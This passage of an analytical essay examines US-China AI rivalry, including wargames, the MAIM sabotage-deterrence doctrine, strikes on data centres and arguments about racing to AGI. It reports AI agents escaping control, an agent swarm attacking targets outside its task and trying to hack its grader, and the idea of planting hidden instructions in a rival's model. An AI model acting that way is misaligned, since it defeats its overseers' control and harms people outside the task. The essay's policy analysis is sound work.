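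China could also retaliate with its own cyberattacks. CSIS's *Red Kraken* calls it the world's most prolific state-based hacker. The Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had persistent access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems, which analysts took as preparation for disrupting them in a crisis. If an American attack delayed China by four months and the retaliation delayed American laboratories by three, the American lead would grow by only one month. Mutual sabotage is the equilibrium in Root's basic game, and the leader may gain almost nothing from it.

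### Who did it?

Step 3 assumes that the victim cannot prove who attacked it. A single operation may well stay secret, but delaying a rival by several months would probably take a long campaign. If each of 20 operations has a 5 per cent chance of being traced to its source, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will be traced. Few people now doubt that the United States and Israel were behind Stuxnet, even though neither government has formally admitted it.

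AI makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an intrusion, because there may be no human attacker. On the second day of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked Australian government servers, according to The Straits Times' *What if an AI system started a war that no one wanted?* (2026). States could pass off attacks as incidents like this one, and could also be wrongly blamed for real accidents.

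Starting in spring 2025, RAND explored that confusion in four runs of an exercise, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. In each run, between 11 and 14 people played the American officials who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

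The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They recognised that they could not prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive action.

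In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A government that had blamed China in the first week could by then have been close to war with a country it needed as a partner. Even a deniable attack may not be safe for the attacker, because a victim that cannot identify who attacked it may still blame the right state without proof, or blame the wrong one.

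The players identified some responses that made sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could take these steps while it waited for better evidence.

The exercise can't show how likely a war would be, because RAND chose both the attack and the culprit, nobody played China, and each run lasted only two hours. It is still useful because it shows which decisions depend on knowing who was behind the attack, and that experienced people had no quick way to find out.

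Limited attacks on military networks would be especially easy to misread. A state that finds intruders in its command systems cannot easily tell whether they are spying or preparing a first strike. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation with American and Chinese participants in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If a state can mistake restraint for preparations to fight, it is unlikely to see an actual intrusion as limited.

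### The Red Kraken game

CSIS's exercise, held on 21 July 2026, is closer to a deliberate attack by a state. Members of two US House committees played Washington, and Beijing was played by Red Kraken, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, set in summer 2027, China has effectively quarantined Taiwan and wants to slow American forces on their way to help.

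Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and the AI systems that manage logistics. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on every target. An attacker who can see this can win five targets by putting six tokens on each. Under these rules, an attacker therefore benefits from concentrating its tokens after seeing where the defender is weak.

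The American team spread its defences widely. Red Kraken first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. It then added attacks on logistics software and the companies that connect shippers with ports. In the third move it attacked the data that planners use to forecast demand and schedule cargo, so that the Americans would make bad decisions while using systems that still seemed to work.

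A delay of a few days could matter a great deal to an army trying to reach Taiwan, but it would matter little in an AI race where the lead is measured in months. The game is therefore stronger evidence for using AI at the start of a war than for using it to sabotage a rival's laboratories. Red Kraken's last move is still relevant to AI research, because a laboratory also depends on data that its staff cannot check by hand.

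CSIS goes too far in claiming that the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing, since nobody could compare the agent's choices with those of Chinese commanders in the same crisis. An agent trained on past Chinese operations will also tend to produce plans that resemble them. League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players represented two nuclear powers with a border dispute, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the causes of escalation by AI players are still unknown. Until researchers understand them, an aggressive move by an AI player could reflect the model, its instructions or the rules of the game as much as the country it represents.

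Exercises are better for studying how beliefs change decisions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND scenario, in which players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. That would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Officials would also use those procedures to ask whether they had identified the right laboratory, how long the laboratory would take to recover and what the rival would do next.

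## Deterring a bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage

States might not try to win the race outright if they expected rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, built a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

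*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that keeps control can dominate everyone else, and an AI that escapes control may destroy everyone. A state that wants to survive will therefore disable the rival's project before it succeeds, and a state that expects its project to be disabled has little reason to start one.

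Hendrycks and his co-authors don't want states to stop developing AI. As Mazarr explains, their strategy also calls for limiting the spread of advanced chips and for making sure no other country reaches superintelligence first. A government that followed it would compete hard in AI while threatening to sabotage any rival that pulled too far ahead.

Delaney separates a prediction from a recommendation in the argument that Hendrycks and his co-authors make about MAIM. They predict that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They recommend that the United States and China advance slowly together while each remains able to sabotage the other. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the result would be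 a disaster.

### The ladder of attacks

Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible attacks in order of severity:

1. Spies find out what the rival's project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack the power plants or cooling systems that a data centre depends on.
4. Armed forces strike the data centre.
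5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Delaney's list includes more violent options, such as assassinating leading researchers and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to wreck electronics across the country with an electromagnetic pulse.

Several measures are meant to keep the threat from causing a war. Each side would explain its escalation ladder in advance, so that the other would not mistake a cyberattack on a laboratory for the start of an invasion. Both would improve their cyber weapons to have an alternative to missiles. They would build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that neither attacked a data centre that was only running chatbots.

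MAIM also requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that its supporters might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI laboratories, because weaker security lets rivals see what is happening and makes cyberattacks more effective. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability to each other in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their missile defences. But unlike a lack of missile defences, weak laboratory security is a risk even in peacetime, because spies and criminals can steal the models at any time.

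### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Destroying the attacker's cities | Disabling the rival's AI project |
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a project is close to giving its owner dominance |
| Timing | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Condition for the threat to work | Enough weapons survive a first strike | The project stays vulnerable |
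| Loss to a state that ignores the threat | Most of its society | Its investment and the time needed to rebuild, plus any war that follows |

The most important differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence are in trigger and timing. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a government knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack. AI development has no comparable event. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War superpowers avoided war with each other because neither could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first at all times.

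Sabotage also threatens a much smaller loss than nuclear retaliation does. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state and holding back is worth 0. If the state would lose only the 10 it had invested, it should race unless the chance that sabotage will stop it is above 91 per cent. Suppose instead that a state could gain 100 from a nuclear attack but would lose 10,000 if its rival retaliated. A 1 per cent chance of retaliation is then enough to deter it.

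MAIM is a stronger deterrent if sabotage could lead to war. If sabotage also carried a 10 per cent chance of a war in which the racing state would lose 1,000, the state would lose 110 on average when its rival sabotaged it. A 48 per cent chance of sabotage would then deter it. But the saboteur would suffer in that war too, which makes its threat harder to believe.

There are two good replies to this comparison. The first is that sabotage can work without deterring anyone, because a state that ignores the threat may still lose its project. The second is that a critic of MAIM has to say what would happen without it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. If they are right, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a doctrine,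 and agreed rules would make that less dangerous. This argument supports the stabilising measures more than it supports the claim that sabotage would prevent a race. Mutual sabotage is also the equilibrium in Root's game, and the players there all keep competing.

### Delaney's version of the argument

Delaney treats China as the saboteur, though the argument applies to any pair of rivals. Russia may have even more reason to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. The prediction depends on five conditions:

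1. China expects American superintelligence to remove the Communist Party from power or end China's position as a great power.
2. China realises this in time to act.
3. China is able to delay the American project by at least six months.
4. China is willing to accept the risk of war.
5. The United States backs down instead of escalating.

Delaney groups the five conditions into three claims and gives a probability of about 70 per cent to conditions 1 and 2, 60 per cent to conditions 3 and 4, and 60 per cent to condition 5. Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying them gives a chance of about 25 per cent that all five hold. Raising each figure by ten points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points gives 15 per cent. So even someone fairly sympathetic to each step should doubt that MAIM already describes the world.

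The conditions also affect each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. If the United States expects China to attack and expects to give in, its best policy may be not to race, or to race only in secret. The possibility of a secret project is a serious problem for MAIM, which works only if states can see what their rivals are doing.

### Whether China would feel threatened in time

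The main objection to condition 1 is that its nuclear weapons would probably still protect China. But MAIM requires only that China expect to be disempowered, and a superintelligence that escaped American control would threaten China whatever the United States intended.

Delaney suggests that the United States could try to reassure China by instructing its models not to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. This is a clever answer to the commitment problem, because the rule would bind the same technology that would tempt the United States to break its promise. But China would have to trust that the rule worked and that the United States had no other model without it, and Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on itself.

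Mazarr questions whether there will be a single moment of danger. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others, and he thinks many of its benefits will take years to reach factories and laboratories. Leaders would then never face a choice between attacking now and losing everything. He finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect such a moment so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

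The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic makes a sudden jump in software more plausible than Mazarr suggests. It has less effect on his argument about factories and armies, because a better model does not by itself produce weapons. States may therefore develop the fear that MAIM relies on late, if at all.

By then, China might not be able to see how close its rival was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is a basic weakness of MAIM. Satellites can show data centres and power lines, and customs records give some idea of how many chips a country has. But a new training method could matter more than another hundred thousand chips, and it may exist only in a few researchers' notes.

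Delaney replies that American companies probably cannot keep Chinese spies out, that a sudden jump would be surprising because AI has improved fairly steadily, and that an intelligence explosion would probably last months or years, which is long enough to notice. However, many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so they might ignore accurate reports from their own spies.

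METR's work at Anthropic suggests that even good access may not be enough to measure how much progress has sped up. METR had the company's cooperation, and its estimates still varied widely. A foreign intelligence agency would have to measure the same thing from stolen documents and satellite photographs. Chinese spies could probably tell that an American company was making fast progress, but they would have much more trouble telling whether that progress was about to become unstoppable.

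### Whether sabotage would work

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is the best-known critique of MAIM and appeared soon after MAIM was published. Mazarr's later essay restates their objection that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney reports the reply that computing power is currently very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage.

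These claims are about different goals. To interrupt one training run, an attacker may need to disable only a few buildings and their power lines. To delay a whole country by six months, it would have to damage several companies' data centres and stop them from renting computers elsewhere. MAIM is supposed to prevent a country from dominating the world, so it depends on the second, harder goal.

The leader could also bury its data centres or spread training across many sites. Both would be slow and expensive, and China might catch up in the meantime. The threat of sabotage would then have had its intended effect without anything being destroyed.

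A subtler method may be more promising. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden instructions in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to let the model control weapons or plan military operations. It could still have a superintelligence, but this fear could keep it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which depends on using the model. A bluff would take almost no effort, but it would become less effective each time American engineers searched the model and found nothing.

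A high-altitude nuclear detonation is the method most certain to work. Delaney thinks a few explosions could set American AI back by years, and that the United States could not intercept them all. China is least likely to use this method, because the explosions would also shut down hospitals, water systems and food distribution, and Washington would probably regard them as a nuclear attack.

### Whether a state would risk war, and whether its rival would back down

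Nuclear powers have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and openly bombing an adversary's civilian AI projects is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. Delaney replies that accepted ideas about strategy can change quickly, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. Fighting over Taiwan would make further attacks seem less extraordinary.

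The lack of a red line is a harder problem. The United States could add chips and lengthen its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, might serve as a red line, but it is a matter of degree and, judging by METR's findings, has already begun without any publicly known attack.

The first of Delaney's two replies is that vague threats can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be more aggressive if NATO never shot any down. The comparison is only partly convincing, because NATO can see a drone on its radar and the uncertainty is about how NATO will respond. With AI, both sides may also be unsure whether the dangerous act has happened.

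The other reply is that China could show where its red lines are by escalating gradually, starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate. But the reason to start with such attacks is that they are deniable, which makes them poor signals. An American company that loses a month to corrupted data learns nothing about Beijing's red lines unless it knows Beijing was responsible, and if it does know, Washington can retaliate.

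The United States might not give in even if China attacked. Delaney does expect most Americans to care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI as well. An American president could also claim to be slowing down for safety, which would be less humiliating than yielding to a threat. But China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence, so Washington might not believe the next one. If China attacked American projects while expanding its own, the United States would see this as an attempt to win the race and would probably escalate.

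Whether MAIM makes the world better depends on how likely it is to end in war. Delaney compares a nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown that leaves the future shared between the two countries, and an American sprint that China does not resist. Suppose a future dominated by the United States is worth 100, a shared future is worth 80, and both a nuclear war and a failure to control superintelligence are worth 0. If a sprint has a 60 per cent chance of producing a controllable AI and a slowdown has a 90 per cent chance, the sprint is worth 60 and the slowdown is worth 72. MAIM is then the better policy if its chance of causing a nuclear war is below about 17 per cent. If the sprint has an 80 per cent chance of producing a controllable AI, it is worth 80, and MAIM is worse even if it never causes a war. People may therefore disagree about MAIM only because they disagree about how hard AI is to control.

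### A training run that may succeed in six months

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American company has started a training run that may produce superintelligence within six months. Before ordering an attack, China's leaders would need at least rough answers to these questions:

- How likely is the run to produce superintelligence and not just a better model?
- What would the United States do with it, and would China's nuclear deterrent survive?
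- Does another company, or another site, have a similar run under way?
- How long would an attack delay the project, and could China use the time?
- Would Washington know who was responsible, and how would it respond?
- How much would China learn by waiting, and when would it be too late?

Suppose the leaders start by giving the run a 10 per cent chance of success. Then they learn that the company has suddenly stopped publishing research. They think this would happen 80 per cent of the time if a breakthrough was near and 20 per cent otherwise, so the chance rises to 31 per cent. A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise it to 64 per cent. But the signs may not be independent, because a company worried about commercial spies might stop publishing and restrict its staff's access to models at the same time.

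China is considering two attacks. A cyberattack has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the run, a 2 per cent chance of starting a war and a direct cost of 1. A missile strike has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the run, a 30 per cent chance of starting a war and a direct cost of 5. A war would cost China 200. The table gives the harm that each attack would prevent on average, minus the harm it would cause, if losing the race would cost China either 100 or 1,000:

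| Chance that the run will succeed | Cyberattack (defeat costs 100) | Missile strike (defeat costs 100) | Cyberattack (defeat costs 1,000) | Missile strike (defeat costs 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3 | −57 | 15 | 15 |
| 31% | 1 | −40 | 57 | 181 |
| 64% | 8 | −14 | 123 | 447 |

If the harm from defeat is set at 100, one warning sign barely justifies a cyberattack, and a missile strike would be no better than a cyberattack even if the run were certain to succeed. If the harm is set at 1,000, a missile strike is as good as a cyberattack before any warning sign appears. The estimate of how bad defeat would be therefore matters more than intelligence about the run, and spying cannot provide that estimate.

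The choice also depends on how bad a war would be. If it would be as bad as the worse defeat, at 1,000, the missile strike is better than the cyberattack only when the run is more than about 47 per cent likely to succeed. China would then need to see both warning signs before the missile strike became the better option.

China would have more evidence if it waited, but the company could by then copy a finished model to other sites, and the United States might use it to block an attack. Mazarr similarly says that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes can veto the rival's threat. China doesn't know when that will happen, so it has a reason to act early, when its evidence is weakest. Rehman and his co-authors feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" for this reason.

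Inspections would help, mostly by ruling out false alarms. Suppose inspectors correctly recognise both dangerous and harmless runs 95 per cent of the time. If they report that the run is harmless, the chance of a breakthrough falls from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Without inspectors, seeing that the company is still publishing would lower it only to 2.7 per cent. But no one yet knows what inspectors should look for. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller would rather make both countries better able to withstand a rival's progress or attack than have them threaten each other's projects.

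### What CNAS proposed in 2026

Most writers on MAIM imagine China attacking American projects. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, considered the reverse in *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS on 27 August 2026. One of its nine recommendations is an exercise in which officials would work out when and how the United States could step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. Others include talking to China about AGI, developing better ways to track progress towards it, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

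Stokes discusses military strikes as one of several options for a state that is about to lose the race, but none of the nine recommendations is to bomb China. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports his argument that such a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes notes that conventional weapons can destroy data centres. But in a passage quoted by the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

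Journalists were less careful. WinFuture's German article *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) described a "crazy proposal" for the United States to bomb China's AGI data centres. Wilkins wrote that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, but CNAS expressly makes no judgement about whether it will arrive and only considers what would follow if it did. But Stokes did include preventive strikes, before China had AGI, among the measures that Washington should consider if China made a surprise breakthrough. At an online event in early September, he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

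An exercise is a sensible way to find out whether officials could answer the questions in the previous example. RAND's crisis exercises, including the one that Predd and colleagues describe, are a precedent. Planning an attack can also show officials how bad an idea attacking would be. But a rival can't easily distinguish an exercise that tests whether to attack from one that prepares for an attack.

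CNAS's own analysis also weakens the case for a strike. According to CNAS, building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. If that takes years, the United States would have time to copy a Chinese breakthrough and would lose less by letting China go first. Stokes admits that American intelligence agencies have for decades not been organised to steal technological secrets, but reorganising them would be far less dangerous than bombing a nuclear power.

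William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear-armed countries. In 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language report, he also calls it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might or might not use them in future. This objection applies to any preventive attack, but it is stronger here because the same chips can train a weapon or run a shopping site. The report acknowledges that a think tank doesn't make American policy, but complains that discussing such strikes in public poisons the atmosphere. WinFuture reports that Chinese state media compared the idea to terrorism.

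Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, responded on 5 September that China should treat a military attack on its data centres as a declaration of war, according to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026). He wrote that China should retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and against targets in the United States, and that it should keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. He said he did not want a war, and that only the prospect of severe consequences would deter an attack.

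Hu doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but his argument is ordinary deterrence by retaliation, which is easier to believe than a threat to start a war over a training run. If Beijing agrees with him, the fifth condition fails for missile strikes, because the target would fight rather than give up its project. But his threat concerned military attacks, and Washington might still think covert cyberattacks are worth the risk. The exchange is some evidence that people in both countries can imagine attacks on AI projects, but not that the threat of them would stop either country from building AGI.

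### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

Iran has already shown that a state at war may attack commercial data centres. Murphy's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates before dawn on 1 March 2026. These strikes were the first deliberate wartime attacks on commercial data centres. A third data centre, in Bahrain, was also hit, though Murphy considers it less clear that Iran aimed at it. The Intercept (2026) treats the attacks in both countries as deliberate and quotes a statement that they damaged buildings and disrupted the power supply.

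Later reports vary in reliability. Georgia Tech cites the Financial Times for another drone strike on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April, but only Iranian state media for an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day. On 11 March a missile, probably American or Israeli, had also hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah.

These attacks show that cheap drones can damage a data centre, and that governments will order such attacks once a war has begun. They are weak evidence for MAIM because Iran was already fighting the United States and Israel, the Emirates and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons, and the Amazon sites provided ordinary cloud computing to customers across the region. Nobody has shown that Iran was trying to delay an AI project.

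The law also treats a strike during a war differently from one that starts a war. Just Security concludes that the law of armed conflict clearly applied to Iran's attacks, but treats whether Iran had any right to use force against the two countries as a separate question. During a war, a state may attack a data centre that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, if destroying it brings a definite military advantage. In peacetime, the state would first need a right to use force. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack, but it would be very hard to argue that a training run is an armed attack.

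The Washington Times (2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened to hit the Stargate AI data centre in the Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. They wanted to protect Iran's power stations, and their threat did not depend on what anyone was training at the data centre.

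## Whether a state should race, and whether its rival is racing

A threat to sabotage a rival's bid for AGI has a purpose only if the rival is making such a bid. People who want their own country to race usually assume that the rival is racing or soon will be. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's strict definition, a state is racing only if its main aim in advanced AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state refuses to slow itself down and tries to slow its competitors. A state that develops AI quickly because AI makes money isn't racing in this sense, though it may appear to be from abroad.

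### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is still the best-known argument for an American sprint. In a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, he wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Five months after he published it, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The case has four premises:

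1. Somebody will build AGI soon, whatever this state does.
2. The rival will not stop.
3. The rival's victory would be much worse than one's own.
4. A state with a long lead can spend part of it on safety.

Aschenbrenner reached the first premise by extrapolation. He expected AI to be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027 if computing power and algorithms kept improving at the pace of the previous decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), agrees that nobody can stop the process, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

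His own company's account of China makes this premise harder to defend. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories have kept close to the frontier through talent, loopholes in export controls and the distillation of American models, and that they have too few chips and too little money to compete without that help. If so, AGI is near mainly because American companies are building it. China would probably build it eventually, but an American slowdown would delay AGI everywhere.

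On the second premise, Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would not hold. He argued that once the US and Chinese governments understood what superintelligence could do, either could break the agreement and build superintelligence within months, and each would expect the other to try. He wanted the United States to gain a clear lead and then offer China a share of the benefits.

The third premise is partly about politics. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how much they could do. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit. It also expects a government to deploy a new model's military abilities within weeks. That is plausible for software that finds security flaws, but much less so for drones, which take time to manufacture.

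Whether a state should race depends partly on how much worse its rival's victory would be than its own. Suppose racing raises a state's chance of coming first from 60 to 80 per cent, but lowers the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI from 90 to 70 per cent. The state values its own victory at 100 and loss of control at 0. With these invented numbers, it should race only if it values the rival's victory at less than about 9. To justify racing against China on these grounds, one would have to show that a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as losing control of the technology altogether.

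A second reason to fear a Chinese victory is that Chinese laboratories may be less careful. Anthropic reports that, as of last year, only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When the US government's CAISI tested models using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are good evidence of weak protection against misuse, but much weaker evidence about loss of control. The most alarming known incident of that kind, the break-in at Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's models.

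Chinese writers have drawn the opposite lesson from that incident. *Who Will Take the Blame for AI That May Escape Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party journal Qiushi, cites it as proof that America's market-led approach neglects safety and could send AI "off the rails". Each side is treating the danger of an accident as a reason to win, which is an example of Tan's saviour premium.

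The fourth premise is the strongest. Aschenbrenner thought that having a two-year lead rather than a two-month one could decide whether a country got through the most dangerous period safely. Anthropic warns that in a close race, companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports both claims, because in it a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions and still win. But a state benefits only if it uses its lead to improve safety, and the habits that win a race make that difficult.

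### How far a leader could slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed to start using up the lead, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of infected computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

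Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He thinks a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) highlights this limit on slowing down.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead is only about three to eight months, which would cover between an eighth and two-thirds of that time. Anthropic had argued in May that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, enough for the full year or two, by closing the loopholes in its export controls and stopping distillation. This explains why Amodei asks for a slowdown and tougher chip controls in the same essay. His proposal meets half of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of a race,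 because the United States would still try to slow China but would also slow itself.

This plan has two problems. A country that used its entire lead for safety would reach the most dangerous stage level with its rival, in the neck-and-neck contest that Anthropic warns about, so it can use only part of the lead. The lead could also give China its strongest motive for a preventive attack. At the pace METR measured in November, a 24-month lead would mean that American models could do tasks about 100 times as long as those Chinese models could do. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

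Critics attacked the plan from both directions. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to slowing down at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed rules for everyone. Tighter controls on Chinese competitors would also help Anthropic's business. These interests don't refute the argument, but they are a reason to want an independent estimate of how large a lead the controls could produce.

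Bauschard finds a deeper inconsistency in Amodei's writing, which warns in discussing safety that AI systems might escape everyone's control but assumes in discussing China that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. Both can be true at different levels of capability, or if developers take different amounts of care. But anyone who argues for winning the race has to explain why the winner would stay in charge, and Anthropic's paper devotes far more space to chips than to that question.

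### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by granting their opponents most of what they want: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and it matters a great deal who gets it. They then list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from its developers', takes over;
- whoever controls an obedient AGI uses it to dominate everyone else;
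- a state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI;
- a series of rapid disruptions overwhelms society's ability to recover;
- people hand over power to AI bit by bit, because anyone who doesn't will fall behind.

Technical safety research addresses only the first danger, misalignment. If each of the five dangers had an independent 5 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 23 per cent, and solving misalignment completely would lower it only to 19 per cent. Dealing with the others takes laws, treaties and public argument, which a country cannot speed up as easily as it can build data centres.

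Racing also makes technical safety research less useful. A developer tests a model for dangerous behaviour so that it can stop if the results are bad. If the race keeps it from stopping, the test achieves very little. When development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

The same paper gives a counterargument. Safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slower AI progress may slow their work too. But Amodei, who has strong commercial reasons to agree, now thinks this argument is out of date. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas today's models offer an "almost endless gold mine" of things to learn.

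The prize may also be smaller than it looks. A country might need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate its rivals, while model theft and sabotage make it hard to get that far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the whole argument into four payoff tables and change one number at a time. The rows below give a state's payoffs at each stage. The last column extends their argument. It assumes that the rival has a 20 per cent chance of holding back if this state races, and gives the chance of mutual restraint that would make it better for this state to hold back:

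| Stage of the argument | Races alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holds back alone | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 53% |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 47% |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 28% |

In the first row, racing is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.4. Holding back is worth 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, so holding back is better when the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to do the same.

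By the third row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer a dominant strategy, because a state gets 3 against a cautious rival whatever it does. This is true only in the strictest sense. Racing is still never worse, and it is better against a rival that races, so a state with the slightest doubt should race if its choice has no effect on the other side. The paper escapes the trap only in the last row, by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. It gives a reason for the change, which is that cooperation lowers the risks of AI without making war more likely, but very little argument for its size. (Katzke and Futerman reach a trust dilemma by a different route, through the dangers of winning.)

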